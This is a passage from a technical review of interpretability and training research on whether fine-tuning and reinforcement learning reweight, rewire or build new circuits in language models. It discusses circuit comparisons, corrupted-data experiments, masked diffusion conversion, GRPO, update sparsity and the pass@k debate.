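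The researchers then patched activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompts, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Patching the final group of heads raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models, but the output of those heads already contains the answer, along with any improvement made earlier in the circuit. Patching the heads that carry the position also helped substantially, and this is better evidence because Llama-7B's own final heads then had to use the signal. The two models must therefore encode positions in a compatible way, and the fine-tuned model's version must have been clearer.

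Of the four grades, this is mostly reweighting, with some rewiring as more heads join the same procedure. Nothing suggests that fine-tuning deleted a circuit or built one with a new mechanism. But there was little pressure for either change, since Llama-7B already solved two-thirds of the problems and training on the arithmetic data never penalized its method. Prakash and colleagues suggest that safe, unbiased base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behavior. Their result is weak evidence for that, because it covers only one ability, which the base model already had.

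### A name-copying circuit under good and bad data

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small directly on the task whose circuit they were studying. In indirect object identification, a sentence says that Mark and Rebecca went to the garden and that Mark gave flowers to someone. The model should name Rebecca, who is mentioned only once.

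Earlier work had mapped the circuit. "Name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads reduce their attention to the repeated name. "Negative name movers" lower the score of the correct name, and backup heads take over if an ablation disables the name movers.

Chhabra and colleagues measured how far the right name's score exceeded the repeated name's. The average was 3.55 before fine-tuning, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. They searched for the circuit again after different amounts of training and also ran the original circuit's heads alone in the fine-tuned model. The table's last column shows the gap between the two circuits, which estimates what the newly added heads contribute.

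| Epochs of fine-tuning | Full model | New circuit | Contribution of added heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The added heads accounted for about a fifth of the circuit's effect after 3 epochs and less than 2 percent after 100, so even very long training worked almost entirely through the heads already in the circuit. Chhabra and colleagues found that the added heads copied existing mechanisms. One backup head began to act as a name mover, and its direct effect on the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they make the right answer less likely.

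Fine-tuning again mainly reweighted the existing circuit, though a few heads changed roles. The test was also about as easy as possible, because the model could already do the task before fine-tuning. By the third epoch, the correct name was about 100,000 times as probable as the repeated one, so further training could hardly change the answers.

In one version of the corrupted data, the researchers replaced the correct name at the end of each training sentence with a random one. After 3 epochs, they gave the model a sentence about John and Mary. The correct name, "Mary", still had the highest score, 21.70, but "Elizabeth", which was not in the sentence, scored 21.40. A test that counted right answers would not have shown a problem, but the name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the S-inhibition heads were suppressing both names in the sentence.

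In the other version, the sentences ended with the repeated name, as in Mark giving flowers to Mark. Within 5 epochs, the average score difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now raised the score of the repeated name and lowered the score of the other one. The negative name movers also reversed, and the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

Chhabra and colleagues conclude that corrupted data alter existing mechanisms rather than add new ones, and that the damage is confined to a few components. I would separate those two claims when judging the depth of a change, because its location is little guide to how deep it is. A head that used to copy the name appearing once and now copies the name appearing twice is part of a different procedure, even if it is the same head. That change, which took 5 epochs, is at least rewiring.

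Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms within a few epochs and made them stronger than before. The researchers found the same pattern in a circuit that GPT-2 uses to produce a year later than the one in the prompt. As with Jain and colleagues' models, this quick recovery doesn't show whether the whole circuit survived or only parts of it.

### Arithmetic that the pretrained model gets wrong

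GPT-2 solves about 98 percent of indirect object problems before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that studies of tasks that models already do well were bound to find that fine-tuning reinforces existing circuits. So they chose five kinds of math problem on which their pretrained models did badly. The table gives accuracy in percent for the main experiments, before and after full fine-tuning.

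| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.8 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 100.0 |

To find circuits, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It compares a prompt with a corrupted version, such as a sum whose plus sign has become a minus sign, and gives each connection (or edge) the score

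$$\left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L\,\right|$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the two prompts, and the gradient of the loss $L$ is averaged over $m = 5$ points between them. A connection scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts and the loss is sensitive to that difference. The top 5 percent of connections formed the circuit.

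Wang and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B through ten checkpoints of LoRA fine-tuning. At each step they counted the components and connections that entered or left the circuit, then divided the average count by the number in the original circuit. On tasks involving addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. The changes became smaller as training went on and were concentrated in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. The researchers conclude, contrary to the two earlier studies, that fine-tuning mainly reorganizes connections to form new circuits.

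Part of the difference in turnover between connections and components comes from how they are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections do. If a circuit has 10 heads with 20 connections each and fine-tuning replaces half of each head's connections, 100 of the 200 original connections are gone but all 10 heads remain. The fixed cutoff also adds to the turnover. When one connection enters the top 5 percent, another must drop out, even if the second one's effect on the answer has not changed.

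It is also unclear what the circuit found before fine-tuning does. In the main experiments, the circuits reproduced at least 77.5 percent of the model's performance, both before and after fine-tuning. But the model got four sums in five wrong before fine-tuning, so a circuit that accurately reproduces its behavior mostly describes how it makes errors. The comparison therefore shows that good arithmetic uses different connections from bad arithmetic, but not that fine-tuning replaced one working method with another.

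The best sign that the changed connections matter is a test in which Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank, which allows more freedom to change the weights, to the five layers whose connections had changed most. They compared this with giving it to five random layers. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7 percent with the chosen layers and 77.5 percent with random ones. On number sequences it was 92.2 percent and 81.7 percent. The circuit comparison had evidently found the layers where a higher rank was most useful, but it required a first round of fine-tuning.

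Their results on two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, come closest to showing a new circuit. The pretrained model solved 0.9 percent of these problems, and LoRA raised this to about 60 percent or more, depending on the rank. The researchers merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and found that 470 of the merged circuit's 1,000 strongest connections were also among the 1,000 strongest for the two-step problems. That is modestly more than the 357 that the two simpler circuits shared with each other. Fine-tuning may have combined existing pieces that had hardly ever worked together, which would count as building a circuit. But the results would look much the same if the pretrained model could already do each step and rarely wrote the combined answer.

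These experiments are better evidence that fine-tuning rewires existing circuits than that it builds new ones from nothing. They also undermine any general claim that fine-tuning only strengthens existing circuits, because that claim was based on tasks where strengthening was enough.

### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

Developers can also change the objective much more drastically. A masked diffusion model starts with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training a masked diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes convert an ordinary model by training it further.

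*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was converted from, and DiffuLLaMA with its original, LLaMA-2-7B. Two of the four tasks, indirect object identification and naming a later year, depend mainly on the preceding text. The other two, Countdown and infilling, depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. In infilling, it supplies a missing phrase from the middle of a text.

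For each task and pair, they took 500 examples that both models solved and kept the 1,000 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Depth is the average layer of the circuit, weighted by how much each layer contributes:

$$\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total score of the components in layer $l$.

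| Task | Models | Overlap | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
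| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues say that the models largely kept their computation for indirect objects but reorganized their computation for Countdown and infilling, and that the later-year task fell between these extremes. The circuits' depths are consistent with this. The Countdown and infilling circuits moved from the middle of the network to its first few layers in both model families, while the indirect object circuit moved slightly deeper.

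The overlaps fit this account much less well. Two sets of 1,000 connections with an overlap of 0.193 share about 324, so Dream had replaced two-thirds of the strongest connections for indirect objects, the task that counts as preserved. For Qwen and Dream, infilling had a higher overlap than indirect objects even though its computation had moved ten layers, so overlap alone would wrongly rank infilling as the better preserved task.

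Ablations give firmer support. Removing the connections that the two indirect object circuits shared cut accuracy to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at about 92 percent. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the shared third of the connections. On Countdown, removing the early structures that the converted model relied on reduced performance far more than removing random or late ones.

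Conversion to diffusion preserved the core of one circuit and extensively rewired others, perhaps building new ones. The results favor the critic's view that a different loss can undo what looked stable in pretraining. But besides changing the loss, conversion lets the model attend to later tokens and revise its answer over several steps, which by itself could move computation to earlier layers. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the objective from the effects of the data and the generation method. The Countdown comparison covers only the problems that both models solved, about 20 percent of the total, so it leaves out those that Dream had newly learned to solve.

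### One computation, several circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives some idea of how different two circuits would look if the model had not changed. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another way of assigning credit backward through the layers.

For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, even though the weights were the same. It is therefore risky to compare the 72 heads that Prakash and colleagues found by path patching with the results that Wang or Kong and their colleagues found by EAP-IG.

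Within one study the problem is smaller, because the researchers use the same method before and after. They still need a baseline, which is the overlap between two circuits found in the same model with separate samples of prompts. Kong and colleagues resampled their prompts and found that the overlap for indirect objects in Qwen and Dream stayed between 0.174 and 0.214. The figure is therefore stable, but we still don't know how far below 1 the overlap would be for an unchanged model. Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare components or individual connections. Li and Subramani compared components, of which a model has hundreds, and overlaps between sets of connections will tend to be lower.

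Redundancy is one reason a single mechanism can yield several circuits. If two heads both copy the right name, a small shift in the weights can push one above the cutoff and the other below it, which changes the circuit but not the procedure. Something somewhat similar happened to the induction heads that Xu followed through pretraining, where new heads took over a function that earlier heads had performed.

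Finding the same components in a circuit before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a particular computation survived, because circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily. Li and Subramani ablated each task's EAP-IG circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating other tasks' circuits. At the level of components, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage on average. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same multi-layer perceptrons, which apparently matter for almost any task.

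Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits of components, but they varied more from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9 percent of each example's EAP-IG circuit. For components, the median was 88.6 percent.

Prakash and colleagues' result holds up against this criticism better than most. They searched only among attention heads, so shared perceptrons cannot account for the match, and they tested what each group of heads does. A patch that moves the model's answer to the third box is hard to explain unless those heads carry information about position. But random heads are an easy baseline to beat, and heads from the circuit for another task would have been a better one. The reversed name movers are more convincing evidence of change than any count of connections,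 because the researchers could say what those heads did before and after fine-tuning.

### Predicting which parts will matter

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, found that when a task was difficult, the pretrained model's circuit for it was a poor guide to where fine-tuning would act. If fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits, the pretrained circuit would show this. They tried instead to predict the circuit that the model would have after fine-tuning.

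Their method starts from a component's attribution score $E_a(\theta)$, which estimates its effect on the answer when the model has weights $\theta$. It then extrapolates to the end of fine-tuning:

$$E_a(\theta_{\text{final}}) \approx E_a(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\bigr]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$S$ is the slope of the score with respect to the weights, $\Delta\theta$ is the first small change that training makes to the weights, and $K$ is how many times larger the full run's change is. Averaging the slopes at both ends accounts for curvature. For instance, if a score is the square of one weight and that weight goes from 1 to 3, the score rises from 1 to 9. Using only the initial slope gives an estimate of 5, while using the average gives 9.

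Computing this requires $\Delta\theta$ as well as the pretrained weights. The researchers get $\Delta\theta$ from a trial run on 1 percent of the training data, at 1 percent of the normal learning rate. They don't know the right $K$, so they average over ten random values from a range that depends on the task.

They tested the predictions by training only the top-ranked fifth of the neurons in Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

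| How they chose the neurons | Language tasks | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.0 | 43.8 |
| Scores in the pretrained model | 95.5 | 55.8 |
| Scores after the trial run | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| Extrapolated scores | 96.3 | 98.8 |

The choice hardly mattered on the language tasks. On arithmetic, the pretrained model's scores were only 12 points better than random selection, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' view that the circuit a model uses while failing at arithmetic differs from the one it uses later. Most of the difference came from the trial run. Extrapolation had a larger advantage on problems with more digits or steps.

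However, high accuracy does not prove that the prediction was right. If training can alter only a fifth of the neurons, whatever it builds has to involve those neurons. The table shows that the method finds neurons that can be trained to do the task well, but unrestricted fine-tuning might have changed different ones. A more direct test compared the predicted ranking with that of a fully fine-tuned model. A small trial run gave better agreement than a larger one, but the researchers ran this test on indirect object identification, where little needs to change. Their baseline, training all the weights, also reached an oddly low 15.7 percent on arithmetic, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

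Still, even such a small nudge gives some useful information about the final circuit. This suggests that the pretrained weights and the new data together largely determine which components will perform the task. We would expect this more if fine-tuning strengthens weak connections that already exist than if it builds circuits out of unrelated parts.

### Features that change jobs or go quiet

Feature comparisons can also show how fine-tuning affected abilities it was not meant to train. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such a comparison for supervised training in which the model imitates step-by-step solutions. This training improved reasoning but severely damaged general performance.

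The researchers fitted a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by two models. They found that features both models had took on new uses in reasoning, and features that appeared only in the base model became weaker. To test which change caused the improvement, they blocked the gradients that would alter each kind of feature, in separate runs. The model still learned to reason when they blocked changes to the base-only features, but not when they blocked changes to the shared ones.

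This is good evidence for reuse because it comes from intervening on training itself instead of comparing models afterward. It also implies that the suppression was a side effect that developers might be able to avoid. Redirecting old features toward a new use is rewiring, and suppressing others is reweighting unless those features have disappeared. The "base-only" label is uncertain, though, because crosscoders can mislabel shared features. Strengthening the reasoning features in the base model, without any fine-tuning, improved its performance by 3.46 percent. This confirms that the features were already there, but the gain is small, so training probably does more than strengthen them.

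Fine-tuning on a narrow subject has a cruder effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained by other researchers on bad medical or financial advice, for example, and others had learned false facts from invented documents. Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

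The researchers could tell from these averages what the fine-tuning had been about. When they translated the averages into tokens, between 20 and 80 percent of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model and the kind of training. Adding the difference to a model's activations as it wrote made it produce text like its fine-tuning data, even in answer to an unrelated request. A GPT-5 agent with access to this evidence and five test prompts identified the general subject for 30 of the 33 models. An agent that could only talk to the models succeeded 39 percent of the time, even with 50 prompts.

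The trace is a nearly constant shift, present whether or not the text has anything to do with the training. To find out what it does, Minder and colleagues removed it by replacing the fine-tuned activation $h_{\text{ft}}$ with

$$P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{ft}}$$

where $P$ keeps only the part along the direction of the shift. This restores the original model's value in that one direction and leaves the rest alone. In three models, it made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. In two of the three, it made them better on ordinary text, which supports the researchers' suspicion that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so it paid to assume that subject all the time.

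A constant push toward cake recipes or risky investments resembles a wrapper and need not involve any new circuit. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened this push. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject of the fine-tuning. In one Llama model, mixing the data also made the model learn the intended false facts less well.

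Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after broad chat training, and they warn against using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for it. The warning also applies to much of the circuit evidence, which comes from narrow training such as 100 epochs on sentences about who gave what to whom. But their method averages over thousands of texts, so it detects changes that push activations in the same direction on every text and can miss those that vary in direction. If chat training raised an activation by 1 on half of the texts and lowered it by 1 on the other half, the average change would be zero, however important the change was for each text.

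## Reinforcement learning and larger post-training budgets

Most of the circuit comparisons involved fairly short training runs, consistent with the premise that fine-tuning is a small part of a model's training. That premise is false for some recent models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) describes a coding model built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, but with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

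### How large post-training has become

Cursor states that 85 percent of the compute for a later model, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. If the other 15 percent is the training that produced Kimi K2.5, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. Cursor began this additional training with more pretraining on a large dataset of code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This stage counts as fine-tuning in the broad sense because it updates a pretrained model, but it keeps the pretraining loss, so the objection that fine-tuning descends a different loss doesn't apply to it.

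Cursor specialized another company's model for coding, so its shares of compute may not be typical. The evidence about general-purpose models is less precise. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It thought that OpenAI had scaled up post-training because this gave better returns, but could not yet readily scale it enough to match GPT-4.5's total. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at a training-data supplier as saying that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers only one supplier's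 projects and doesn't measure the share of compute.

OpenAI has since published how well its base models predict held-out text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that this score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The lack of change may be partly an artifact, because the held-out dataset was small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. The scores improved again from GPT-5.3 onward, so pretraining still matters.

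Post-training's share of training also depends on what a developer counts. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* (2026) reports that DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained more than ten specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and had one final model learn from all of them. Counting only the final model's own training would leave out all of the specialists' reinforcement learning.

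A training stage's share of the cost also differs from its share of the compute. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but at only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could then account for a third of all operations but half of the total cost.

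Post-training's share of the training budget need not keep rising. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the optimal split always gives pretraining the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share rises and then falls as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with 20 million parameters could reach a higher reward in reinforcement learning if they had been pretrained on more tokens. Both results come from systems far smaller than commercial models, but they suggest that pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other.

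### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. The result $A_i$, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than average. The weights then take a gradient step that increases

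$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$. This is the supervised fine-tuning rule with two differences: the model wrote the answers itself, and each has a weight that can be negative.

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The training step makes every token of the correct answer more probable, including any useless remarks, and every token of the wrong answers less probable, including any sound reasoning. These errors tend to average out over many groups of answers.

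Most methods also limit the size of the change. Clipping stops a batch from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set amount from its value when the model wrote the answer. The penalty for drifting from the original model is optional, and several recent methods omit it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so the model could drift further over a long run than a fixed reference would allow. Using a penalty is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that a model stays near its starting point.

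### One training run, four different shares

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divided the compute budget into generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating rewards, and found that runs with about the same total compute earned different rewards depending on the split. When too much compute went to attempts, the model's capacity to learn was underused. Too much on updates could leave the model with too few new attempts to learn from.

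This makes the share of compute a poor guide to the amount of learning. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps, then spends the same compute on reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes roughly 6 more, so this phase covers 7.5 trillion tokens. Assume each answer has 10,000 tokens and earns one reward, and each step uses 64 answers to each of 512 prompts.

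| Measure | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Equal | Equal | 50% |
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 43% |
| Gradient steps | 500,000 | 23,000 | 4.4% |
| Targets or rewards | 10 trillion | 750 million | 0.0075% |

The illustrative run uses half of all training compute but takes less than a twentieth of the steps. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, its 23,000 steps give a movement budget of about 0.07 per weight, roughly a thousandth of the pretraining budget of 75. The run still has almost ten times as many steps as the window in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' large models.

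Reinforcement learning can change a model more than one would expect from the number of rewards. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, but the update uses the gradients of every token in a 10,000-token answer. The reward only determines whether those tokens become more or less likely. The rest of the update depends on what the model wrote, so reinforcement learning relies heavily on what the model can already do.

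### Waiting for a success

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the weights do not change. (A penalty for leaving the original model could still move them, but it would not teach the task.) When a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 64 contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9999^{64} \approx 0.0064$$

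or about 0.6 percent. On average, it would take more than 150 such groups to find one that teaches anything.

A simple model shows how much more this matters for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. Let one score $z$ determine the probability of success, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Supervised fine-tuning on a correct answer raises $\log p$, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is $p$. With very small steps, the score grows at the rates

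$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1-p \quad \text{(supervised)}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p) \quad \text{(reinforcement)}$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model learns from a correct answer only when it happens to write one.

| Starting success rate | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Time to reach 50%, supervised | Time to reach 50%, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 3.1 | 13 |
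| 1 in 100 | 47% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10.2 | 10,017 |

A very low initial success rate slows supervised fine-tuning about threefold but slows reinforcement learning several hundredfold. GRPO reduces this difference by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes a lone success in a group of 64 count about eight times as much. The model still learns nothing from groups without a success.

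This supports the claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits. For reinforcement learning, the reason is that a procedure the model never carries out, even by accident, can't earn a reward, whether training is short or long. But this limit applies to each update, so a long run can get past it in stages. Suppose that a model solves easy problems one time in ten and hard ones one time in 10,000. Training on the easy problems may strengthen steps that the hard ones also need and raise the success rate on hard problems to one in ten, making them useful for training too. After several such stages, the model could be using a procedure that it would almost never have used at the start.

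### Sparse updates and rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights, which might suggest that even large runs leave most of the model's computation intact. One of the ten models they studied was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. After more than 8,000 steps, 86 percent of its weights were unchanged.

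Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether the unchanged weights mattered to the outcome. For two models, they identified which weights had changed, then restarted training from the same point and updated only those weights. At least 90 percent of the resulting weights matched those of the model trained without this restriction to within 0.00001, and all matched to within 0.0001. On a set of math problems, one of the restricted models scored 72.2 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for its unrestricted counterpart.

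However, nearly every weight matrix in the model had a similar share of the changed weights, and the updates were nearly full-rank, so they could affect any circuit.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on answers like those it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while training on preferred and rejected answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. The penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, with 69.8 percent of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8 percent without it.

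They also believed that most weights received no updates, which started the dispute about numerical precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent kept the same rounded value after it. Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to the 16-bit bf16 format whenever the model runs. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 typically needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes.

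Two other groups measured the same effect. In *AuroraRL* (2026), when a training step changed weights in the precise copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, only 1.27 percent of those weights also changed in the rounded copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the effect in five kinds of reinforcement learning, including one that trains models to act as agents. More changes were visible in another 16-bit format with finer spacing between values.

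But these studies compare one step with the next, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of whole runs. Over thousands of steps, small changes can accumulate in the precise copy until they are visible even after rounding. *The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding therefore can't be the whole explanation, and that reinforcement learning also tends to change certain weights. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60 for each matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

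Some of that overlap could come from rounding. Small weights need smaller changes to reach a new rounded value, so two unrelated runs would tend to show changes in the small weights, which the chance baseline doesn't account for. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns, which is better evidence that training itself favors certain weights.

*The Path Not Taken* reports that most of the sparsity disappeared when the learning rate was raised. Long training also seems to reduce it. Only 36 to 38 percent of the weights stayed the same in two models from the ProRL project, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on math, code, science and logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an apparent exception, but Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance that can miscount unchanged weights, so its figure is not directly comparable with ProRL's. The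 share of changed weights is poor evidence about circuits because it depends so much on the learning rate, number format and counting method.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Another way to look for new structure is to ask whether the trained model can solve problems that the original never could. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

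$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better than the original models with a single attempt but worse when the number of attempts, $k$, was large, across several model families and tests of math, coding and visual reasoning.

Suppose, for example, that the original model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

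Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent without giving the models new abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning. We would expect this difference if reinforcement learning only works once a model has produced a successful answer, since the stronger model can supply answers that the weaker one would never have written.

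The comparison is weaker on problems with short answers, where high scores at large $k$ can reflect luck as well as ability. If a model reaches the right number through faulty reasoning once in 500 attempts, its pass@1024 is 87 percent.

ProRL, published a month later by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. *Scaling Up RL* reports gains from prolonged training of 14.7 percent in math, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent in logic puzzles for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These large gains in ordinary scores can't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues also found that training helps when $k$ is small. The starting model had also already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, so the gains do not show what reinforcement learning can do with a model fresh from pretraining.

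*Ring-Zero* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. It reports on reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while the success rate on single attempts kept climbing. The paper interprets the first phase as expanding the range of problems the model can solve, and the second as making it more reliable within that range.

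The early rise is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can never increase pass@k at large $k$, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned something new. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, even though the model could already solve the problem. *Ring-Zero* itself describes the first phase as unlocking capabilities dormant since pretraining. Showing that an ability was absent would require evidence that the original model's success rate was practically zero, and ruling out rates near 1 in 10,000 takes far more than 1,024 attempts.

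### New abilities without new circuits

A model that goes from never solving a problem to solving it every time may not have gained a circuit. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so they can use the same circuit many times in one answer. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and each must be right. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would probably fail every time in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99 percent, the model solves the problem 82 percent of the time. Reweighting one circuit could account for the whole improvement.

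A model can also gain a circuit without gaining an ability. Converting ordinary language models to masked diffusion moved the computation for some tasks to much earlier layers, even on problems the models could solve before and after the conversion. Training could also replace a slow, unreliable procedure with a better one for the same problems, and pass@k at large $k$ would not detect this. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds no abilities, while ProRL's supporters argue that it does. Whichever side is right, reinforcement learning may build new circuits or only strengthen existing ones.

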